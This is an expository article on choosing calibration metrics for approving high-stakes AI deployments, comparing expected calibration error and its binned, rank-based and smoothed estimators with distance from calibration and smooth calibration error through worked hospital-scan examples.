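# Choosing a calibration metric for high-stakes AI deployment decisions

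## Calibration and what a deployment rule asks of a metric

A model that predicts probabilities is calibrated if, for every p, the event happens in a fraction p of the cases to which the model assigns probability p. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives the usual medical example, in which about 70% of the patients to whom a diagnostic system assigns a 70% chance of a disease should have it. Let Y be 1 for a patient who has the disease and 0 for one who doesn't, and let f(X) be the probability that the model computes from the patient's data X. The model is calibrated if $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)] = f(X)$.

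The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting and applies to groups of cases. If a meteorologist forecasts a 0.7 chance of rain on Tuesday and it rains, that single outcome doesn't show whether 0.7 was right. Gupta and Ramdas (2021) point out in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* that anyone can instead collect all the days with a forecast of 0.7 and count the wet ones.

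People who act on predictions want calibration because it lets them take the numbers at face value. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, illustrate this with an umbrella. Suppose carrying one on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one has a loss of 0.9. Carrying it then minimizes expected loss once the chance of rain reaches 10%. Someone who sees only a calibrated forecast can do no better than treat it as the true probability and apply that 10% cutoff. The same is true for people with different losses, though their cutoffs will differ. In medicine, miscalibration leads to systematic over- or undertreatment, according to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024).

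Real models are never perfectly calibrated. A calibration metric measures how far a model is from perfect calibration, which scores zero, and a hospital or regulator can compare the score with a limit. But several such metrics exist, and they can lead to different conclusions about whether the same model is safe to use.

### From many answers to yes or no

The definition covers events that either happen or don't. A classifier that sorts tumours into five grades produces five probabilities for each patient. Extending the definition literally would require each grade to occur at its predicted rate among all patients with the same five probabilities, but hardly any two patients share all five. Gupta and Ramdas estimate that this version becomes infeasible to achieve or verify at about four or five classes.

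So practitioners reduce the problem to yes-or-no questions. The most common way is to keep only the top-label confidence, which is the probability the model gives its first-ranked answer, and compare it with whether that answer is correct. The other common way is to take one class at a time, for example by comparing the probability the model gave to grade III with whether the tumour is grade III.

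A model can appear calibrated on top-label confidence even when its confidence is far from its accuracy for individual classes. Gupta and Ramdas construct a case with two equally common kinds of patient. The model predicts disease 1 for the first kind and disease 2 for the second, each time with confidence 0.6. The first prediction is right 20% of the time and the second is always right. Average accuracy is therefore 60%, so the model counts as perfectly calibrated on top-label confidence, although 0.6 is far from the accuracy for either kind of patient. Checking each predicted class separately reveals the error. They found a milder version of the problem in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, tested on ten classes of small photographs. Among predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, overall accuracy matched the average confidence of 0.545, but accuracy was roughly 0.2 when the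 model picked one class and 0.9 when it picked another.

For language models, the yes-or-no question is usually "is this answer correct?" Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that the standard metrics need only a confidence score and a correctness label for each example. The label is often easy to get from an exact match with a reference answer, a passed unit test, or a verified final result in mathematics. The confidence score is harder because it can come from at least three sources: the probabilities the model assigns to the pieces of text it generates, a percentage it gives when prompted, or an evaluator's interpretation of behaviour such as hedging and refusal. A model may have well-calibrated text probabilities and poorly calibrated percentages, or the reverse, so a calibration figure means little unless the reader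 knows which confidence score was used. For percentages and similar measures, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that confidence exceeds accuracy on average. With open-ended text, where many different answers would do, neither confidence nor correctness has an agreed definition, so calibration can no longer be reduced to a yes-or-no question.

### Calibrated and useless

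If 8% of a clinic's patients have a disease, a program that predicts 8% for every patient is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help decide whom to treat. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, compares this base-rate predictor with the true probability for each patient. Both are calibrated, but only the true probability carries any information. Gopalan and Hu observe that two calibrated forecasters can also give the same day different chances of rain, such as 60% and 30%, because each number describes a different collection of days.

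A model that gives every answer 0.9 confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help identify its errors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's example of a constant 0.7 shows the same thing. Slightly earlier, however, they compare two models that are both right 90% of the time, only one of which gives its errors low confidence, and they name calibration as the property that separates the two. The better model also has discrimination, the medical statisticians' word for giving higher probabilities to the cases where the event happens.

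Proper scoring rules account for both properties at once. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a predicted probability once the outcome is known. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) defines a rule as proper if no prediction has a lower expected penalty than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other prediction has a higher one. The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is coded as 0 or 1.

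A Brier score by itself is a poor measure of calibration. Someone who gives 0.5 to every toss of a fair coin is as well calibrated as anyone can be, but still scores 0.25 after a million tosses. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) elicited percentages from 15 frontier language models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. But it ranked the models by Brier score, which mixes calibration with how informative the percentages are. Its evidence suggests a real gap between accuracy and trustworthy confidence, but the Brier score alone can't show how much of that gap is miscalibration.

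### Two models for the same scans

A small example is enough to set the metrics against each other. Half of a hospital's scans show disease. Two models give these probabilities of disease:

| | Healthy scans | Diseased scans |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Model B | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Constant prediction | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A constant prediction of 0.5 is calibrated because half of the scans come from diseased patients. Every prediction from model A or B is within 0.01 of that constant. If clinicians treat whenever the predicted probability is above 0.5, they treat all of the diseased patients and none of the healthy ones when they use model A, but all of the healthy patients and none of the diseased ones when they use model B.

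Model A is a version of an example from *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022). Model B comes from *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025), which presents it as a rain forecast that alternates between 50.01% on dry days and 49.99% on rainy days.

Strictly speaking, neither model is calibrated. None of the scans to which A gives 0.49 are diseased, and all of those to which it gives 0.51 are. B has the same fault with the groups reversed. It is hard to say how bad this fault is. Both models could be called almost perfect, because shifting each prediction by 0.01 would make them calibrated. They could just as reasonably be called terrible, because they give nearly even odds to cases whose outcome is certain given the prediction. A clinician may not care about either argument, because A is excellent at this cutoff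 and B is deadly. Nobody would knowingly deploy B, but a calibration metric still has to give it a score.

### What an approval rule needs

A deployment rule might approve a model if its calibration error is below a threshold t. In the version that Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) study in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, the developer trains a model on half of the data and estimates its calibration error on the other half. The developer deploys the model if the estimate is below t by a margin that allows for sampling error, and otherwise predicts the average outcome in the second half for every case. This fallback is safe because the base rate is calibrated. But a constant prediction can't distinguish between cases, so good calibration doesn't show that a model is useful, and the rule needs a separate check for that.

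For such a rule to work, the metric needs four properties.

The metric should be stable under tiny changes in the forecasts. In Gopalan and Hu's example, changing a forecast from 60% to 59.999% shouldn't cause large changes in the error, particularly as low-precision arithmetic routinely discards digits that small. Otherwise a model could pass before rounding and fail after it. Błasiok and colleagues formalize this requirement using a model's distance from calibration, defined as the average change in predictions needed to reach the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. They call a metric *consistent* if powers of this distance bound it from above and below. A consistent metric is therefore small when, and only when, the model is close to a calibrated one.

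Statisticians also use "consistent" to describe an *estimator* that converges to its target as the data grow, whether or not the target is a good one. An estimator can therefore be consistent even if its target is not a consistent measure in the sense of Błasiok and colleagues. For example, Chatterjee and Barber prove that their estimator converges, for any fixed model, to a squared form of expected calibration error (roughly, the average gap between predicted probability and true frequency), and expected calibration error is not a consistent measure. We use the full terms "consistent measure" and "consistent estimator" to distinguish the two senses.

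The second property is that a limited sample, such as an approver's 2,000 scans, should be enough to estimate the metric. Rossellini and colleagues call a metric *testable* if one can estimate it reliably from finite data without assumptions about the model. This requirement is stronger than having a consistent estimator. A consistent estimator converges for each model as the sample grows, but there may be no single sample size large enough for all models, and the approver doesn't know which kind of model they have.

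Third, the metric should be relevant to decisions. Rossellini and colleagues call a metric *actionable* if a small value guarantees that acting on the predictions is nearly as good as acting on the best reinterpretation of them. For example, a clinician who discovered that Model B's predictions run backwards could reinterpret them by treating patients below 0.5 instead of above it, and would get every case right. The harm of taking B at face value is the difference in outcomes between those two policies. Rossellini and colleagues' clinical example also involves a cutoff. A doctor rarely needs to tell a 73% risk from a 74% one, but does need to know whether a patient is above the 80% mark that triggers immediate attention.

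The last property is resistance to gaming. Once approval depends on a metric, developers will tune for it, and even honest developers can do harm by picking the training run with the lowest measured error. A metric is *truthful* if its expected measured error is lowest when the model reports the true probabilities. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) began the systematic study of this property. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) show that with the metrics known before theirs, replacing every prediction with the average prediction never raises the measured error on a test sample and often lowers it. A developer whose model is just above the error limit could therefore pass by averaging its predictions, even though this discards information.

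These demands conflict, as model B shows. If we shrink its 0.01 to 0.0001, every decision at the 0.5 cutoff is still wrong. A stable metric must give this version of B a score near zero, almost the same as it gives the constant 0.5, but an actionable metric must give it a large score. Testability and actionability also conflict. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove that no metric can have both in full if people act on the predictions exactly as stated. They avoid this conflict by having people round the predictions before acting on them.

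Researchers take four positions on which demands to put first. Most practitioners stay with expected calibration error, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes as the metric that publications usually report. Chatterjee and Barber also keep it as the target but replace the usual estimator. Błasiok and colleagues hold that distance from calibration is the ground truth and that a good metric tracks it. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, want a metric that bounds the harm miscalibration does to people who act on the predictions. Rossellini and colleagues and Bairaktari and colleagues share this aim but offer versions that a finite sample can support. Hartline and colleagues put truthfulness first, and Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, extend their approach to models with more than two possible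 answers. Some researchers have contributed to more than one position. Lunjia Hu has co-written papers for three of the four, and Rina Foygel Barber for two.

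## The case for expected calibration error

### Exact and binned versions

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between the probability a model predicts and how often the event happens at that prediction. In the notation used above, the exact ECE of a model f is

$$\mathrm{ECE}(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)]-f(X)\,\big|\,\Big].$$

The inner expectation is the true frequency of disease among all patients who get the same prediction. The outer expectation averages the gap between that frequency and the prediction over all patients. Suppose a model gives half of its patients a prediction of 0.2 when 30% of them have the disease, and gives the other half a correct prediction of 0.7. Its exact ECE is 0.05.

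A test set doesn't reveal the true frequencies, and most models rarely give two patients exactly the same number. So practitioners sort similar predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_m$ and compute

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\mathrm{bin}}(f)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{|B_j|}{n}\,\big|\bar y_j-\bar f_j\big|,$$

where n is the number of patients, $\bar y_j$ is the fraction of patients in bin j who have the disease, and $\bar f_j$ is their average prediction. Equal-width bins divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, while equal-count bins each hold the same number of patients. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, describe 15 equal-width bins as the most popular choice. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View...*, see no consensus and give 10, 15 and 20 as the usual numbers.

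Ten patients are enough to do the sum by hand:

| Prediction | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With two equal-width bins, the lower bin holds six patients. Their average prediction is 0.20 and two have the disease, so the gap is 0.133. The upper bin holds four patients with an average prediction of 0.80, and three have the disease, so the gap is 0.05. Binned ECE is 0.6 × 0.133 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.10.

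Binned ECE depends on the choice of bins, even when the patients and the model stay the same. With two equal-count bins, the patient at 0.35 moves to the upper bin, the gaps become 0.03 and 0.09, and binned ECE falls to 0.06. With a separate bin for each patient, it rises to 0.31, because each outcome is 0 or 1 and therefore far from any mid-range prediction.

### What speaks for it

ECE is easy to interpret. A value of 0.05 means that the predicted probabilities are off by five percentage points on average, which a hospital board can understand without training in statistics.

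ECE can also be shown in a reliability diagram, which has one bar for each bin. The bar's height is the fraction of cases in which the event happened, so a calibrated model's bars follow the diagonal. Kängsepp and colleagues point out that the usual diagram doesn't show the average prediction in each bin. In their example, the bar for predictions between 0 and 0.1 has a height of 0.08, but the average prediction in the bin is 0.02, so the gap is 0.06. A perfectly calibrated model whose predictions in that bin averaged 0.08 would have an identical bar. They fix this by tilting the top of each bar 45 degrees, parallel to the diagonal. The vertical distance between the two lines is then the bin's error, and its average over all patients is the binned ECE. The tilted tops also show binning's assumption that the model is off by the same amount for everyone in a bin.

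Then there is habit. Because most papers report ECE, a developer can compare a new model with published ones, provided that the bins match.

The better arguments concern exact ECE. A small value guarantees that the model is close to a calibrated one. Replacing each prediction with the true frequency among the patients who received it produces a calibrated model, and the average size of the change is the exact ECE. The nearest calibrated model is at least this close, so the distance from calibration (dCE) is at most the exact ECE.

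A small exact ECE also limits the harm of taking predictions at face value. Rossellini and colleagues consider a clinician who treats patients when the prediction reaches a cutoff τ. The loss is τ for treating a healthy patient and 1 − τ for failing to treat a diseased one. They prove that the clinician's expected loss is at most the exact ECE above the expected loss under the best reinterpretation of the predictions. Suppose the model predicts p for a group of patients whose true frequency of disease is q. Acting on p is a mistake only if p and q are on opposite sides of τ, and the mistake then adds an expected loss of |q − τ| per patient. Since τ lies between p and q, this added loss is at most |q − p|, and the average of |q − p| over all patients is the exact ECE.

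The bound is nearly tight for model B, whose predictions are reversed. At a cutoff of 0.5, taking B at face value loses 0.5 more per patient than reversing the rule, and B's exact ECE is 0.51. Model A's exact ECE is 0.49, even though it gets every decision right at that cutoff. The bound has to cover every cutoff, and a clinician with a cutoff of 0.6 who took A at face value would treat nobody and lose 0.2 per patient on average, even though A's predictions separate the healthy from the diseased perfectly.

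Both guarantees are for exact ECE, while papers report binned ECE. A small binned ECE guarantees neither.

### Jumps under tiny changes

Exact ECE can change abruptly when predictions change only slightly. A constant prediction of 0.5 has an exact ECE of 0, but model A, whose predictions are all within 0.01 of 0.5, has an exact ECE of 0.49. The constant gives healthy and diseased scans the same prediction, and the frequency of disease at that prediction is 50%. If the two groups get even slightly different predictions, the frequency of disease is 0% at one prediction and 100% at the other. Moving the predictions closer together, to 0.4999 and 0.5001, still gives an exact ECE of 0.4999.

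Binned ECE depends on the number of bins. Błasiok and colleagues note that with equal-width bins, it is 0 in this example if the number is odd and about 1/2 if it is even. An even number puts a boundary at 0.5, which separates A's two groups, so binned ECE is 0.49. An odd number puts both groups in the middle bin, where the average prediction and the average outcome are both 0.5, so binned ECE is 0. (Beyond 49 bins, the middle bin is too narrow to hold both groups.) A therefore scores 0.49 with 10 or 20 bins. With 15, the most popular setting, it scores 0, the same as Model B, even though A's predicted probability is wrong for every patient.

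Błasiok and colleagues expect real neural networks to resemble this example. A network is likely to give each patient a slightly different number, in which case exact ECE may greatly overstate how far the network is from calibration.

Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, reply that such jumps are rare. They prove that with finitely many possible inputs, exact ECE can jump only at a model that gives two different inputs the same probability. Such models form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being one. They suspect that noise in the data and in training prevents such ties in real models.

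This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the constant prediction is one of the coincidences and is also the fallback in the approval rule. A model can also be very near a jump without being at one, as A is. Chidambaram and colleagues give a counterexample showing that, when the data are continuous, a jump can occur without this kind of coincidence.

Give each patient two measurements. The first, $x_1$, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second, $x_2$, falls in the upper half of its range with probability $x_1$, and the patient has the disease exactly when it does. A model that predicts $x_1$ is calibrated, and hardly any two patients share a prediction. Now round the predictions to a fine grid, then nudge them slightly up for healthy patients and slightly down for diseased ones. Exact ECE leaps from 0 to about 1/3, however fine the grid. (Chidambaram and colleagues give the figure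 as 1/2, but the integral in their proof comes to 1/3.)

Their general theorem shows that exact ECE is continuous at a model if and only if the model's ECE equals the average distance between its predictions and the true probabilities given everything known about each patient. So ECE jumps at every perfectly calibrated model that doesn't already predict those true probabilities. The jumps only go upwards, so a small enough change to a model can turn a low ECE into a high one, but not the reverse.

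Chidambaram and colleagues remove the jumps by blurring the predictions. Most classifiers first compute a number h(X) of any size, called a logit, and then turn it into a probability with an increasing function ρ. Logit-smoothed ECE adds random noise ξ to the logit before measuring the gap:

$$\mathrm{LS\text{-}ECE}(h)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \rho(h(X)+\xi)]-\rho(h(X)+\xi)\,\big|\,\Big].$$

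The noise mixes patients whose predictions are nearly equal, which makes the metric continuous for any distribution of data. The metric can also be estimated, with an estimation error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\sigma}$ for n cases and noise of scale σ. Chidambaram and colleagues tested it on 1,000 cases from a version of the two-group example with predictions even closer to 0.5. As they increased the number of bins from 1 to 100, binned ECE swung between about 0 and about 1/2. The smoothed version stayed near 0 except when the noise was very wide.

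"How Flawed Is ECE? An Analysis via Logit Smoothing" uses logit-smoothed ECE to check binned ECE, and doesn't present it as a better metric than its rivals. If the binned and smoothed figures agree, as they did for the image classifiers tested in the paper, the binned figure probably doesn't depend much on the choice of bins. But the bound on losses doesn't hold for logit-smoothed ECE. For example, with normally distributed noise of scale 0.01, the version of model B with predictions of 0.5001 and 0.4999 has a logit-smoothed ECE of only about 0.02.

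### Why no sample is large enough

A more basic objection is that nobody can estimate exact ECE reliably without making assumptions, however much data they collect.

Suppose a model gives every patient at a hospital a slightly different prediction close to 0.5, and each patient has the disease with exactly the predicted probability. The model is then perfectly calibrated. At a second hospital, every patient is drawn at random from a register of two billion of the first hospital's patients, which records who has the disease. Each prediction now belongs to one person, whose outcome is fixed, so the true frequency at that prediction is either 0 or 1. The model is therefore off by about 0.5 for everyone.

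An approver with 2,000 scans can't tell which hospital they came from. The only clue would be the same person appearing twice, which has about a 0.1% chance of happening. Any estimator must therefore produce almost the same estimate for both hospitals, and that estimate will be badly wrong for at least one.

Chatterjee and Barber use this construction, adapted from earlier work, to prove a bound for squared ECE, which averages the squares of the gaps. If the predictions are close to c, squared ECE is 0 in the first hospital and about c(1 − c) in the second. The best an estimator can do is to answer halfway between. Its worst-case average error is therefore at least

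$$\frac{c(1-c)}{2},$$

which is 0.125 for c = 0.5. The bound holds for any model whose possible predictions fill an interval around c. It doesn't shrink as the sample grows, because one can always imagine a longer register.

In a related result, Rossellini and colleagues prove that if a training procedure guarantees a low exact ECE for every possible distribution of data, the models it produces must usually be piecewise constant, with steps instead of a continuous range of outputs. This rules out logistic regression and Platt scaling, a common method that corrects a finished model's probabilities by fitting a logistic curve to them.

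### Comparing neighbours

No real disease works like the register, and Chatterjee and Barber's reply is an estimator that fails only when the truth is about that erratic. They call it rankECE. Write Z for the prediction f(X). If two patients had exactly the same prediction Z and independent outcomes Y and Y′, the average of (Y − Z)(Y′ − Z) would be the squared gap at Z, because the chance variation in the two outcomes cancels out. Since real patients rarely share a prediction, rankECE sorts them by prediction and multiplies each patient's error by the next one's:

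$$\widehat{\mathrm{rankECE}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\big(Y_{\pi(i)}-Z_{\pi(i)}\big)\big(Y_{\pi(i+1)}-Z_{\pi(i+1)}\big),$$

where π(1), π(2) and so on are the patients in increasing order of prediction. There are no bins to choose. For the ten patients above, the result is −0.105. An error can't be negative, but an estimate from so small a sample can.

The expected value of rankECE is never negative. Nor does it ever exceed squared ECE, whatever the model, so rankECE doesn't systematically make models look worse than they are. It can make them look better. By how much depends on the model's average error at each prediction, $r(z)=\mathbb{E}[Y-Z\mid Z=z]$. Chatterjee and Barber prove that the shortfall is at most

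$$\frac{\lVert r\rVert_{\mathrm{TV}}+1}{n},$$

where $\lVert r\rVert_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the total variation, adds up all the rises and falls of r as z goes from 0 to 1. If the true frequency never falls as the prediction rises, the total variation is at most 2, and with 2,000 scans the shortfall is at most 0.0015. In the hospital with the register, r flips between about −0.5 and 0.5 from one person to the next, so the total variation is enormous and the bound is useless.

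An approver can't confirm from the data that the total variation is small. Chatterjee and Barber consider the condition mild because standard classifiers usually learn smooth or monotone functions. But r also depends on how the true frequency varies with the prediction, and that relationship may not be smooth even if the model is.

Even so, rankECE improves on bins. With n cases, it underestimates squared ECE on average by at most 4K/n more than K bins would with unlimited data. Its advantage can be large when the errors alternate. Chatterjee and Barber describe a model whose predictions are too low by a fixed amount, then too high by the same amount, over many cycles. If the amount is 0.2 and there are 100 cycles, squared ECE is 0.04. Ten bins capture at most 0.004 of it, whereas the expected rankECE from 10,000 cases is at least 0.032.

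They also tested rankECE on four pretrained classifiers that judge whether a product review is positive. With samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews, it was generally closer to the reference value than binned estimates were. But the reference was itself a binned estimate, computed from 50,000 reviews and corrected for noise, so the test couldn't detect errors that cancel within the reference's bins.

Part of the guarantee about decisions still holds. Suppose the clinician may reinterpret predictions only with functions that have at most M rising or falling stretches. Compared with the best such reinterpretation, taking the predictions at face value adds a loss of at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{rankECE}+8(M+1)/n}$, where rankECE stands for the expected value. With 2,000 scans and M = 1, this bound is 0.09 even when rankECE is zero.

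The jumps remain, however. Models A and B give many patients the same prediction, and Chatterjee and Barber order such patients at random. Almost every patient's neighbour then has an identical error, so rankECE is about 0.24 for A and 0.26 for B, the squares of their exact ECEs. RankECE is close to 0 for the constant prediction.

### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Model B's perfect score with 15 bins is an example of a general problem. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that for any fixed set of bins, and any continuous model that never gives two inputs the same prediction, there is a population on which binned ECE is 0 and exact ECE is at least 0.49. In the paper's construction, the model's predictions are much too low for half of the patients in each bin and much too high for the other half. More data doesn't help, because these errors cancel even when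 the bin averages are exact.

On a whole population, binning can understate exact ECE but provably never overstates it, so splitting bins can only bring the figure closer to the truth. With 15 bins, one image classifier's estimated error was about 0.02 (using a root-mean-square version of ECE), but finer bins showed that the error was at least twice that.

Finer bins also add noise on a finite sample, as the 0.31 for ten one-patient bins shows. Roelofs and colleagues found in simulations that binned ECE can be too high or too low. The best number of bins grows with the sample size, but it also depends on how the true frequency varies with the prediction, which is what the approver is trying to find out.

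For an approval rule, cancellation in wide bins is more dangerous than noise from narrow ones, because cancellation can lead a hospital to approve a bad model, while noise can lead it to reject a good one.

### Repairing the bins

The simplest repair is a debiased estimator, which estimates the noise in each bin's squared gap and subtracts it. If a bin holds m patients, its squared gap is on average the true squared gap plus a noise term, the variance of the individual errors divided by m. In the ten-patient example, the lower equal-width bin has a squared gap of 0.018 and a noise term of about 0.04, so chance could easily explain the gap. Kumar and colleagues took the method from meteorology and proved that the sample size it requires grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the ordinary estimator's grows in proportion to the number of bins. But the debiased estimator still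 estimates binned ECE, so opposite errors within a bin still cancel.

Other repairs choose the bins differently. Roelofs and colleagues found equal-count bins less biased than equal-width ones, and their monotone sweep also sets the number of bins automatically. It starts with one bin and adds more until the frequency of disease falls from one bin to the next, then goes back to the last number of bins without a fall. They reason that a well-trained model's true frequencies should rise with its predictions, so any fall is probably noise. In their simulations, debiasing was more accurate for perfectly calibrated models and the sweep for miscalibrated ones. Kängsepp and colleagues use cross-validation to choose the number of bins whose tilted bars best predict outcomes left out of the fit.

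Błasiok and colleagues recommend shifting all the bin boundaries by the same random amount, then adding the average bin width to the result. The random shift ensures that no prediction is always near a boundary. The added width allows for errors that cancel within bins, so the total is an upper bound on dCE.

The two hospital models show how much these choices matter. The table assumes a very large test set and averages over the random shifts:

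| | Constant 0.5 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ECE | 0 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 10 equal-width bins | 0 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 15 equal-width bins | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Monotone sweep | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 10 bins, shifted, plus width | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Square root of rankECE | 0 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The sweep gives B a perfect score even though B's predictions run backwards, which is alarming. Splitting B's patients into two bins puts the diseased ones in the lower bin and the healthy ones in the higher bin, so the frequency of disease falls from the first bin to the second. The sweep assumes that this frequency never falls, so it treats the drop as noise and returns to a single bin, where all of B's errors cancel. Random shifting is steadier, but it gives A and B the same score and adds 0.10 to the score of a perfectly calibrated constant prediction.

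Developers can also change the model instead of the metric. If a model can output only ten different probabilities, a large enough sample will contain many patients for each one. Anyone can then estimate the true frequency for each probability, which makes exact ECE testable. Kumar and colleagues' scaling-binning calibrator limits the outputs this way by fitting a smooth correction to them, sorting the corrected values into equal-count bins, and replacing each value with its bin's average.

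Rounding discards information. Rounding to the nearest tenth turns both A and B into the constant 0.5. Their exact ECE is then 0, which is appropriate because no reinterpretation of a constant would lead to better decisions. But rounding also removes the information in A's predictions that separated every diseased scan from every healthy one.

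## The case for distance from calibration and smooth calibration

### A standard for judging metrics

Better estimators of ECE are useful only if exact ECE is the right target, and Błasiok and colleagues argue that it isn't. They observe that earlier papers mostly gave a formula for calibration error and a way to compute it, but seldom explained why they chose that quantity. Without that explanation, a hospital can't tell which metric is wrong when two give conflicting results for the same model.

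Their standard comes from property testing, a branch of computer science that measures how far an object is from having a property by how much of the object would have to change. For calibration, the object is the model and the change is the average adjustment to its predictions. The distance from calibration is

$$\mathrm{dCE}(f)=\min_{g\ \text{calibrated}}\mathbb{E}\,\big|f(X)-g(X)\big|,$$

where g ranges over all perfectly calibrated models for the same patients. A dCE of 0.03 means that somebody who knew everything about the patients could calibrate the model by moving its predictions three percentage points on average, and couldn't do it with less.

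This definition rules out the jumps that occur in exact ECE. If a model's predictions change by 0.001 on average, its dCE changes by at most 0.001. No equally stable metric that is zero for every calibrated model can exceed dCE, because it is zero at the calibrated model nearest to f and can rise by at most the distance from that model to f, which is dCE. Exact ECE is also zero for every calibrated model, so it can exceed dCE only because it isn't stable in this way.

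One could object that averaging the absolute changes is arbitrary, and that averaging their squares would put more weight on a few large errors. Błasiok and colleagues prove that this choice doesn't affect which metrics count as consistent measures. Written out, the condition on a metric μ is that there are positive constants a, b, c and s such that, for every model and population,

$$b\,\mathrm{dCE}(f)^{s}\;\le\;\mu(f)\;\le\;a\,\mathrm{dCE}(f)^{c}.$$

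The upper bound prevents false alarms. Exact ECE violates it on model A, and the Brier score does so on a fair coin. The lower bound prevents missed errors, and binned ECE violates it. The ratio s/c measures how loosely μ follows dCE. A metric proportional to dCE has a ratio of 1.

### What predictions and outcomes leave out

Even if dCE is the standard, it usually can't be calculated from a test report, because it depends on the patients' data X and most reports contain only predictions and outcomes.

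The dependence arises because every calibrated model sorts patients into groups and predicts, for each patient, the frequency of disease in their group. Ten patients can be grouped in 115,975 ways. In a whole population, the possible groupings depend on which patients differ in the recorded data.

Model A is a small example of this. Predicting 0.5 for every scan calibrates it and moves each prediction by 0.01. If software can tell individual scans apart, swapping the predictions of 49% of the diseased scans with those of 49% of the healthy ones also calibrates the model, with a slightly smaller average change. The scans at 0.49 are then 49% diseased and those at 0.51 are 51% diseased. Only 49% of the predictions move, each by 0.02, so the average change is 0.0098. For model B, the same method requires swapping 51% and gives an average change of 0.0102, so the constant prediction of 0.5 remains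 the nearest calibrated model. To two decimal places, dCE is 0.01 for both models.

The difference can be far larger. Błasiok and colleagues prove this with a construction that works as follows for two clinics using the same model:

| Share of patients | Prediction | Chance of disease, North clinic | Chance of disease, South clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | 50% | 60% |
| 10% | 0.4 | 100% | 60% |
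| 40% | 0.6 | 50% | 40% |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0% | 40% |

At both clinics, 60% of the patients with a prediction of 0.4 have the disease, as do 40% of those with a prediction of 0.6. The predictions and outcomes at one clinic therefore look the same as those at the other, however many patients an approver tests.

At North, swapping the predictions of the two small groups calibrates the model. This changes the predictions for 20% of patients by 0.2, so dCE is at most 0.04. At South, nothing in the data identifies a small group whose predictions are worth changing. The best repair is to predict 0.5 for everybody, and dCE is 0.1.

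Now let the predictions be 0.5 − α and 0.5 + α, and let each small group hold a share α of the patients. The dCE is at most 4α² at North and exactly α at South. (The paper gives 2α² for North, but the two small groups together hold 2α of the patients, and each of those patients' predictions moves by 2α.) With α = 0.01, the dCE is at most 0.0004 at North and exactly 0.01 at South.

This limits every metric that uses only predictions and outcomes. Such a metric has the same value μ at both clinics. If it is a consistent measure, the upper bound at North requires $\mu\le a(4\alpha^2)^c$ and the lower bound at South requires $\mu\ge b\,\alpha^s$. Together they give

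$$b\,\alpha^{s}\;\le\;a\,4^{c}\,\alpha^{2c}.$$

As α approaches zero, this can remain true only if s/c is at least 2, so no such metric can do better than a quadratic approximation to dCE.

Since the same test data fit many populations, Błasiok and colleagues define two further distances. The *lower distance* is the smallest dCE that any population with those predictions and outcomes could have, and the *upper distance* is the largest. The lower distance is also the smallest average change in predictions that achieves calibration when patients with the same prediction can be given different new ones, in whatever way helps most. The upper distance is the smallest average change that achieves calibration when patients with the same prediction must be given the same new one. For model A, the lower distance is 0.0098 and the upper distance is 0.01. For model B, both are 0.01.

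### Smooth calibration error

The smooth calibration error, smCE, is the leading way to approximate the lower distance. Błasiok and colleagues trace it to Sham Kakade and Dean Foster, who introduced it in 2008 under the name "weak calibration" to study forecasting and games. Its definition is

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)=\max_{w}\;\mathbb{E}\big[w(f(X))\,(Y-f(X))\big],$$

where w ranges over functions with values between −1 and 1 that are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that w never changes by more than the prediction does.

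One can think of w as a betting plan in which an auditor stakes w(v) on the disease, at the odds the model implies, for each patient with prediction v. A stake of 1 earns 1 − v if the patient has the disease and loses v otherwise. No plan makes money on average against a calibrated model, so any average profit is evidence of miscalibration. smCE is the largest average profit available to an auditor whose stakes vary slowly with v. Gopalan and Hu show that exact ECE is the largest average profit without any limit on how fast the stakes vary.

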